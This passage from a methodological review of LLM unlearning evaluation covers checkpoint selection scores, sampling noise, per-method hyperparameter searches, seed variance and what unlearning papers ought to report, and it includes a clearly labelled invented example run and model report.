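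| Degraded share, for reference | 1% | 6% | 30% | 75% | 98% | |

Step 200 has the highest plain harmonic mean, even though 75% of its replies are degraded. If we add fluency as Dorna and colleagues do, step 150 scores highest, but 30% of its replies are still degraded. It beats step 100 because its forget score is 0.20 higher, which outweighs the diluted fluency penalty.

SCE selects step 100. Without the square, the score $s(1-g)$ also selects step 100, but only by 0.66 to 0.63. The square widens the lead enough that a moderate error in either measurement wouldn't change the choice.

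The 95% floor also selects step 100, but partly by luck, because utility and degradation happen to worsen together in this example and step 100 clears the floor by only 0.01. If utility at step 100 had been 0.94, the rule would have selected step 50, where the model still gives 60 of the 80 answers. If utility at step 200 had been 0.89, the 90% floor would have selected step 150.

Step 100 still leaks 24 answers, which could be unacceptable for private data. A developer who needs more forgetting should change the training settings, because every later checkpoint in this run leaks less mainly because its replies are broken. For hazardous knowledge, a developer who accepts garbled answers might reasonably choose step 200, after checking that harmless prompts close to the topic still work.

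### Small samples and noisy maxima

With only 15 replies, a selection score can be badly wrong. If none of the 15 is degraded, the true share of degraded replies could still be as high as 18%. Suppression $s$ is also coarse, with only seven possible values if the original model endorsed the narrative in six of its 15 replies.

If a researcher scored the invented run's checkpoints on 15 prompts instead of 100, a rough calculation that treats the errors at the two steps as independent suggests that step 150 would rank above step 100 on SCE about one time in five. The chance falls to about one in twenty with 50 prompts and well below one in a hundred with 150. Using the same prompts at every step should lower these chances, because a hard prompt affects both scores.

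When scores are noisy, choosing the checkpoint with the highest one also introduces a bias. That checkpoint scored highest partly by luck on the prompts used, so its score overstates its quality, and the overstatement grows with the number of checkpoints compared. If five checkpoints are equally good and their errors are independent, the highest score will on average be 1.16 standard errors above their true quality.

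In the full LENS evaluation, some of the chosen checkpoints did poorly. For Gemma and the NATO narrative in Simplified Chinese, 72% of the replies from GA-Retain's chosen checkpoint were degraded, so its SCE can't be above 0.08. Sampling error alone is an unlikely cause, because at a true rate of 72%, a random 15 replies would include five or fewer degraded ones only about once in 500 tries. Perhaps the 15 prompts were unusually easy, or no checkpoint in that run did well.

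For Qwen and the Taiwan narrative in Traditional Chinese, the checkpoints chosen for all four methods endorsed the narrative in 88 to 103 of 150 replies, compared with 64 for the original model. All four runs used the same 15 selection prompts, so an unrepresentative set could have biased every choice in the same direction. SCE also sets negative suppression to zero, so it doesn't distinguish a checkpoint that changed nothing from one that made the problem worse.

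Labelling errors add to the noise. On 381 hand-labelled answers, about a quarter of the replies the classifier marked as endorsements did not meet the annotator's strict definition, and the classifier missed about a quarter of the replies that did. The hand-labelled answers were replies to direct prompts, so they don't show how well the classifier handles replies to attributed or contrastive prompts.

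Makovska and Fletcher state that the 150 evaluation prompts include the 15 used for selection. Because those 15 are only a tenth of the total, the bias is small compared with the failures above. Reporting results on only the other 135 would remove it without extra work.

Utility floors have the same problem. On 500 random MMLU questions, an accuracy of 58% has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points, while a floor at 95% of the original model's accuracy allows a drop of only 2.9 points. Testing the original and unlearned models on the same questions measures the difference more precisely, but a checkpoint close to the floor can still pass or fail by chance.

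### Whether to tune on the forget set

Dorna and colleagues argue that when the job is to remove a known set of examples, as in TOFU and MUSE, the developer can legitimately keep testing the model on those examples and adjusting the training before release. This is because the developer has the examples and is responsible for removing exactly those. In ordinary machine learning, choosing a model by its test score is a mistake because the aim is to do well on new data.

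They add the condition that tuning should use only measures a developer would really have, which excludes any that need a retrained model or a perfectly matched set of unseen examples. The selection in the ReGLU study breaks this condition on TOFU, because forget quality compares each checkpoint with a retrained model. Selecting checkpoints this way is fine for studying what a method could achieve, but a developer couldn't do it.

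The argument is convincing for a deletion request that lists particular records, but weaker when the forget set is only a sample of what the model should stop producing. Nobody can list every question about a dangerous technique or every way of alluding to a brand, so settings tuned on a fixed list may work better on those prompts than on others. Ożóg and colleagues therefore keep three separate sets of prompts for each brand: one for unlearning, a small one for choosing the learning rate and number of epochs, and one for the final evaluation.

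Separate data did not guarantee a good choice, however. For Mistral-7B, the GA settings chosen on the validation prompts gave an average quality grade of 3.77 in the final evaluation, compared with 4.54 for the original model. The average covers 20 brands, so quality may have fallen moderately for all of them or collapsed for a few.

Even for a fixed list of records, tuning on the forget set justifies the choice of checkpoint, but the winning score is still biased because it was used to make that choice. Generating the replies again doesn't remove the bias, because a model that always picks its most likely token will give the same replies to the same prompts. The final check needs new wording, such as paraphrased questions.

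### Choosing in two rounds

LENS's two-stage design is a sensible way to save computation, but the failures above suggest a larger first sample and more than one finalist. None of these studies tested the procedure below, so its sample sizes and limits are only suggestions.

In the first round, the researcher can start by measuring every checkpoint's retain loss and its extraction strength on the forget set, including at step 0, since neither requires generating text. After dropping checkpoints with too much retain drift or almost no forgetting, the researcher can generate replies from the rest to about 50 forget prompts and 50 ordinary ones. Any checkpoint with more than 10% degraded replies in either group can also be dropped, unless garbled forget answers are acceptable. The researcher can then rank the remaining checkpoints by forget score, ideally averaged over neighbouring checkpoints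 so that one unusually good score doesn't decide the ranking. Averaging is a bad idea when the useful checkpoints span only a step or two, as they did for GA on TOFU's smallest forget set.

Unlike a single combined score, separate limits let a reader see exactly what the chosen model had to satisfy. SCE is still useful for ranking checkpoints when many pass the limits, or for finding the promising part of a long run.

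In the second round, the best three checkpoints answer at least 150 new prompts, including paraphrases and questions close to the forgotten subject. With 150 prompts, a 6% rate of degraded replies has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. If two checkpoints score too close to separate, the earlier one is usually safer. Someone should read at least 20 replies from the chosen checkpoint, since automatic checks can miss fluent answers to the wrong question. If none of the three meets the limits, the right decision is to reject them all and change the training settings.

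## Comparing methods and reporting the result

The ranking of two unlearning methods can reverse when the learning rate changes, or even when only the random seed does. A comparison is therefore only as reliable as the hyperparameter search behind it, and readers can judge that search only if the paper describes it.

### How a shared learning rate decides the winner

Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, compared nine unlearning methods on multimodal models, which answer questions about images as well as text. The models had to forget real people, landmarks, car brands and fruits. In one experiment, they applied RMU and KL minimisation (gradient ascent with a KL penalty) to LLaVA-1.5-7B, using the same settings for both. The score was average performance on held-out retain questions minus average performance on held-out forget questions, so higher is better.

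At a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, RMU was clearly the best method and KL minimisation seemed to have no effect. At $5\times10^{-5}$, KL minimisation was the best by a wide margin. A benchmark that used the same learning rate for every method could have ranked either one first, depending on the rate.

Chew and colleagues also plotted the fall in forget performance against the fall in retain performance for every configuration of the nine methods on LLaVA. Many configurations lay on the diagonal, where the two falls are equal. After each method was tuned separately, the strongest ones reduced forget performance much more than retain performance.

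With separate tuning, neither KL minimisation nor RMU ranked higher on both models. On LLaVA, KL minimisation came third of nine and RMU fifth, while on Qwen3-VL-8B RMU came fourth and KL minimisation seventh. KL minimisation may have ranked lower on Qwen because the search stopped at too low a learning rate. It hardly changed that model, and its selected rate, $2\times10^{-5}$, was the highest tried. On LLaVA, the study tried rates up to $5\times10^{-5}$ and selected the highest. Overall, 11 of the 16 learning rates that the study selected were at the top of their grids, so higher rates might have done better.

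GradDiff ranked first on LLaVA, but its scores are a reason to read the model's replies. Accuracy on text-only multiple-choice questions about the forgotten concepts fell from 80% to 0%, although the sample questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. Written answers to forget questions also had a ROUGE-L of zero. The model may have stopped choosing an option at all, but the study did not measure fluency, so its results can't confirm this. Written answers to retain questions scored higher than before unlearning, so any degeneration was probably limited to the forget prompts.

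### How far this applies to text-only models

Chew and colleagues think the sensitivity to settings arises partly because multimodal unlearning is harder, and they point out that text-only comparisons commonly use one shared configuration. The effect may well be smaller for text, but two studies of RMU on the same text-only task suggest that tuning can change its rank there too.

Yüce and colleagues tuned RMU on Llama-3.1-8B and TOFU's 10% forget set. A judge model's score for leaked answers fell by 87%, while the score on retained questions fell by 1.3%. RMU ranked third of nine methods by the difference between the two drops, ahead of several newer methods. The researchers say this ranking contradicts earlier literature and attribute it to adequate tuning.

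*Temper-Then-Tilt* (Block, Mohri and colleagues, 2026) used RMU as a baseline with the same model size and forget set. The paper's method, T3-Unlearning, freezes the model and uses a small classifier to adjust its next-token probabilities. RMU had a model utility of 0.000 in all five runs. The two studies use different metrics, but a model with no measurable utility could hardly have kept almost all of its score on retained questions.

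The different rules for choosing settings probably explain much of the gap. Block and colleagues chose each method's settings by forget quality alone, because a rule that favoured utility could select the original model. On the 5% forget set, this led them to an RMU configuration with a respectable forget quality of 0.532 but, again, a utility of 0.000. Yüce and colleagues searched for settings using a score that also rewards retention.

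Settings may also fail to transfer between text benchmarks. Chew and colleagues used NPO with identical hyperparameters to remove two kinds of knowledge. Knowledge added by fine-tuning disappeared mostly within the first epoch, while knowledge from the original training faded much more slowly. TOFU tests the first kind and WMDP the second, so a run length tuned on TOFU could be too short for WMDP. However, their experiment used questions about images and didn't test text-only models.

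### What a fair search requires

Each method needs its own search over settings, from those that barely change the model to those that cause full forgetting. Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026) searched this way in *Forget What Comes Next* to compare six existing methods with their own, PINT, which trains the model's internal representations to carry less information about the next token of a forget text. They started from each method's published settings and extended the ranges in both directions until the runs covered both extremes. Where a small change in a setting sharply changed the result, they added values in between.

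Testing too narrow a range of learning rates can make a method look useless. Chew and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B to answer "I don't know" to questions about fruits, using four learning rates. In the example they show, the three lower rates left accuracy on the forget set almost unchanged after eight epochs, and only $2\times10^{-4}$ worked. Researchers who stopped at $10^{-4}$ would have concluded that the method fails.

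**Equal budgets.** A comparison is fairer when each method gets the same number of trials, because a method's best score is biased upward and the bias grows with the number of trials. If the settings are equally good and their errors are independent, the bias averages 1.5 standard errors with 9 trials and 2.2 with 50.

Shkabrii and colleagues gave every method nine runs on one of their eight tasks, removing the traces of random noise added to some sequences during a model's original training. For most methods, these runs combined three learning rates with three values of one other setting. Gradient ascent has no other setting, so it got nine learning rates. The researchers evaluated each run every 25 steps. The published timings imply runs of about 200 steps, which gives about 72 checkpoints per method.

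Two methods can use different amounts of computation even with the same number of runs. One NPO run took 23 minutes, while one gradient ascent run took 8. Evaluating a single checkpoint took about 10 minutes, so the eight evaluations in a run took several times as long as the training. It makes sense to report both the number of runs and the total computing time.

For the other seven tasks, Shkabrii and colleagues don't describe a fixed number of runs per method. The whole study used about 2,400 settings and 2,000 GPU-hours. This is far more than most developers could run, so it's unclear how each method would do with a small compute budget.

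Many comparisons tune the learning rate and the loss settings but train every method for the same length. Shkabrii and colleagues do this within each task, and Choi and colleagues used ten epochs throughout. A shared length penalises methods that unlearn slowly or that reach their best point early and then deteriorate. Scoring intermediate checkpoints removes most of this problem without extra training. For example, Chew and colleagues trained every method for eight epochs but could choose a different epoch for each.

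Block and colleagues searched learning rates from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ and 10 to 20 epochs for NPO, but always trained SimNPO for ten epochs at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$. SimNPO still did better than NPO on the 10% forget set, so the lack of tuning didn't change which of the two ranked higher there, but it may have widened the gap between SimNPO and T3-Unlearning.

### Comparing whole frontiers

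Methods can be compared without choosing one checkpoint for each. Shkabrii and colleagues plot all of a method's settings by forgetting and utility, then keep those that no other setting beats on both, which form the method's frontier. They rescale forgetting so that the original model scores 0 and the target scores 1, express utility as a fraction of the original model's, and calculate the area under the frontier. An area of 1 means the method reached the target without losing any utility. PINT averaged 0.95, and no other method averaged more than 0.90.

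The frontier shows what a method can do at several levels of forgetting, so the result depends less on one selection rule. But it takes the best result at each level, so a larger search can improve it but can't make it worse. It also doesn't show whether a developer could have found those settings without using the test scores. Another way to compare methods is to mix each unlearned model's weights with those of the original model until all methods retain equally well.

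The frontier also doesn't measure degeneration on forget prompts. On TOFU, a model that gave empty replies about the forgotten authors and kept its utility would get full credit. At its strong setting, PINT did mostly give empty answers to questions about those authors.

### Variation between seeds

Even with identical settings, results can vary widely. Block and colleagues ran every method with five random seeds. These are some of the forget-quality scores for Llama 3.1 8B on TOFU's 10% forget set, where higher is better:

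| Method | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 | Seed 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T3-Unlearning | 0.758 | 0.758 | 0.758 | 0.322 | 0.758 | 0.671 |
| SimNPO | 0.967 | 0.003 | 0.641 | 0.700 | 0.367 | 0.536 |
| NPO | 0.094 | 0.367 | 0.322 | 0.078 | 0.065 | 0.185 |
| GradDiff | 0.322 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.002 | 0.065 |

SimNPO's score ranges from 0.003 to 0.967, so a paper that used only one seed could have reported it as the best method (the first seed) or as a failure (the second). A randomly chosen SimNPO run from this table beats a randomly chosen T3-Unlearning run about one time in three. Their means differ by 0.135, with a standard error of about 0.19, so five seeds are not enough to tell which method is better on this score.

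Much of the spread arises because forget quality is a p-value. With 400 questions, a p-value of 0.967 means that the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions is about 3.5 percentage points, and a p-value of 0.003 means that it is about 13 points. The gap, which measures distance from the retrained model, differs by a factor of less than four, while the p-value differs by a factor of about 300. Reporting the gap would make the variation easier to interpret.

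A single run is more informative when the measure varies little between seeds. SimNPO's model utility stayed between 0.643 and 0.671 over the same five seeds, and RMU's was zero in every run on both forget sets. One run would have been enough to detect RMU's collapse, but not to rank two working methods by forget quality or to tell whether a method passes the usual 0.05 threshold.

Seeds used for tuning shouldn't count in the final average. Block and colleagues chose settings on seeds 1 and 2, then included both in the five seeds they reported. GradDiff's mean is 0.161 on the two tuning seeds but below 0.001 on the other three, which suggests that the search selected its settings because of one lucky run. T3-Unlearning's lead over SimNPO shrinks from 0.135 on all five seeds to 0.043 on seeds 3 to 5.

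Yüce and colleagues ran each final model only once because of the cost of computing and judging, and they acknowledge this as a limitation. Their own method, ATWU, beats RMU by 5.8 points out of 100. It is hard to say how much of that lead would remain if the runs were repeated.

### Searching with a cheap score and judging the finalists

The best evaluation is often too expensive to repeat for every setting. Yüce and colleagues use a judge model that checks replies to several paraphrases of each forget question, with and without examples in the prompt, and counts the worst leak. One final evaluation pass cost about US$180 in judge fees, so repeating it for each of 50 trials would have cost about US$9,000.

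For the TOFU search, they therefore used the difference between two extraction strengths (ES), which needs no judge:

$$\text{ES}_\Delta = \text{ES}_{\text{retain}} - \text{ES}_{\text{forget}}$$

The search was Bayesian, so it used the scores of earlier trials to choose the next settings. For each method, the first stage ran 50 trials on a one-billion-parameter model, beginning with the published settings. The optimiser, batch size and learning-rate schedule stayed fixed. Only the selected checkpoints went to the judge.

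Extraction strength takes little compute, but it can be a misleading measure of forgetting. A model that gets everything right except the last token has an extraction strength of zero, as if it had forgotten the whole answer. In a comparison of two methods on the smaller model, FUNDIAL had an $\text{ES}_\Delta$ of 0.712 and ATWU had 0.717, so a search that used only this score would have treated them as nearly equal. Their judge-based scores, which are the forgetting achieved minus the damage to retained answers, were 35 for FUNDIAL and 78 for ATWU.

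It can also favour degenerate models, because $\text{ES}_{\text{forget}}$ is one-sided. The retain term ensures that a model that can't reproduce anything scores about zero overall, but a model that still reproduces the retain answers can score well even if it writes gibberish on forget prompts or ordinary requests. Longer searches increase this risk, because a search that finds settings that produce such models will keep returning to them.

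The judge can also miss the problem, as it did with JensUn, a method that replaces the usual losses with bounded measures of the difference between probability distributions. In the main TOFU comparison, JensUn had the highest forget score of all nine methods and the second-highest judge-based score, at 88 out of 100. But its replies to ordinary instructions were very repetitive. A fluency score based on the variety of word sequences fell from 546 to 236, and JensUn scored only 11% in a comparison with the original model's replies, where equal quality would give 50%. The judge-based score measures whether replies contain the right answers, so broken replies to other requests don't lower it. Yüce and colleagues found the collapse because they measured fluency separately.

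A researcher could catch many of these cases by running the text check suggested earlier for saved checkpoints on the best five trials for each method. The judge could then score every trial that passed, instead of only the best one.

### What to report

Forget scores can fail to detect degenerate text. In an extreme example from *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a model unlearned with gradient ascent answered a question about an author's parents by repeating the word "always", yet got the best possible value, 0.00, on answer probability, ROUGE-L and an inverted truth ratio.

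The items below would let a reader spot this kind of failure and the tuning problems described above.

| Item | Why it matters | Published example |
|---|---|---|
| Search ranges and budget | A best value at the edge of its range suggests that the search stopped too early | Chew and colleagues list every learning rate tried; Shkabrii and colleagues state the number of runs for one task |
| Selection rule and data | A rule based only on forgetting can select a model with no utility | Block and colleagues name the score and the tuning seeds |
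| Chosen step | A choice at the first or last checkpoint may mean that the run failed or ended too soon | Makovska and Fletcher |
| Whole trajectories | They show how quickly a good model turns into a bad one | Maini and colleagues plot each run as a path |
| Degraded share on forget and retain prompts | Damage can be limited to one group | Partial: Lu and colleagues count gibberish on forget questions only; Bushipaka and colleagues cover both groups with average grades |
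| Retain drift | It can reveal damage that multiple-choice tests miss | Makovska and Fletcher report perplexity and KL |
| Results for each seed | An average can hide runs that failed | Block and colleagues |
| Unselected sample outputs | Authors can otherwise pick the few good replies | Shkabrii and colleagues choose one example by a fixed rule |

Chew and colleagues recommend a separate search for each method, and Yüce and colleagues call for uniform tuning protocols. Treating the other rows as requirements is a judgement based on the failures above. The degraded share is the least established item, because neither example includes it for both groups of prompts.

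The chosen settings belong in the report along with the ranges searched, because they can reveal problems that a table of scores doesn't show. For TOFU's 5% forget set, Block and colleagues list GradDiff's selected forget weight as 0.0. If the listing is correct, the best GradDiff run had its forget loss switched off, so it was ordinary training on the retain set at a high learning rate. Its poor result would then be weak evidence of how well GradDiff works.

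Shkabrii and colleagues also measure retain drift. On the noise-removal task, their utility score is the original model's perplexity divided by the new model's, both measured on 1,000 held-out sequences. PINT scored 91%, so perplexity rose by about 10%. The best of the other methods scored 63%, a rise of about 59%.

Researchers need to set a rule for choosing samples before anyone reads the replies. Shkabrii and colleagues took the first forget question that the original model answered exactly as in its training data and that the retrained model couldn't answer. They also chose the PINT model by rule, taking the one whose forget ROUGE was closest to the retrained model's. In the example, PINT replaces the real occupations of an author's parents with plausible invented ones. One example can't show how common such replies are, so ten or twenty chosen by the same kind of rule would be more useful.

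### A model report

If a paper about the invented run with 100 forget prompts reported only the forget score and relative utility, many readers would prefer step 200 to step 100 because they wouldn't know that the replies at step 200 were degraded. A fuller report for step 100 needs only a few paragraphs. The results at each step come from the earlier table, and the rest, including the settings and the final test, is invented for this example.

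> We trained a one-billion-parameter model with NPO ($\beta = 0.1$) and a retain loss of weight 1. We tried eight learning rates from $10^{-6}$, which barely changed the model, to $10^{-4}$, which made it collapse. Each run lasted 250 steps at a constant rate after warm-up, and every method in the comparison had eight runs of this length. We saved a checkpoint every 50 steps and tested it on 100 forget prompts and 100 ordinary prompts. Among checkpoints with at least 95% of the original utility and no more than 10% degraded replies in either group, we chose the one with the highest forget score, which was step 100 at a rate of $10^{-5}$. In that run, the forget scores at steps 50, 100, 150, 200 and 250 were 0.25, 0.70, 0.90, 0.99 and 1.00, relative utility was 0.99, 0.96, 0.93, 0.90 and 0.55, and the degraded shares on forget prompts were 1%, 6%, 30%, 75% and 98%. On 150 new paraphrased forget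 prompts, the original model gave the target answer 118 times and the selected model 39 times, for a forget score of 0.67. Nine of the selected model's replies were degraded (6%, with a 95% interval of 3% to 11%), as were two of its replies to 150 new ordinary prompts. Its loss per token on held-out retain text rose by 0.08, which raises perplexity by about 8%. Two further seeds, which we did not use for tuning, had forget scores of 0.61 and 0.72 at step 100 on the same new forget prompts, with degraded shares of 5% and 11%. The appendix contains the replies to the first 20 forget prompts and 20 ordinary prompts in file order. The model still gives about a third of the answers it should have forgotten, so we do not recommend it for deletion requests.

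The run with the second extra seed exceeds the 10% limit on degraded replies. With 150 prompts this could be chance, but it suggests that step 100 is close to the edge of the usable range. Saving checkpoints every ten steps between 50 and 150 would locate that edge more precisely.
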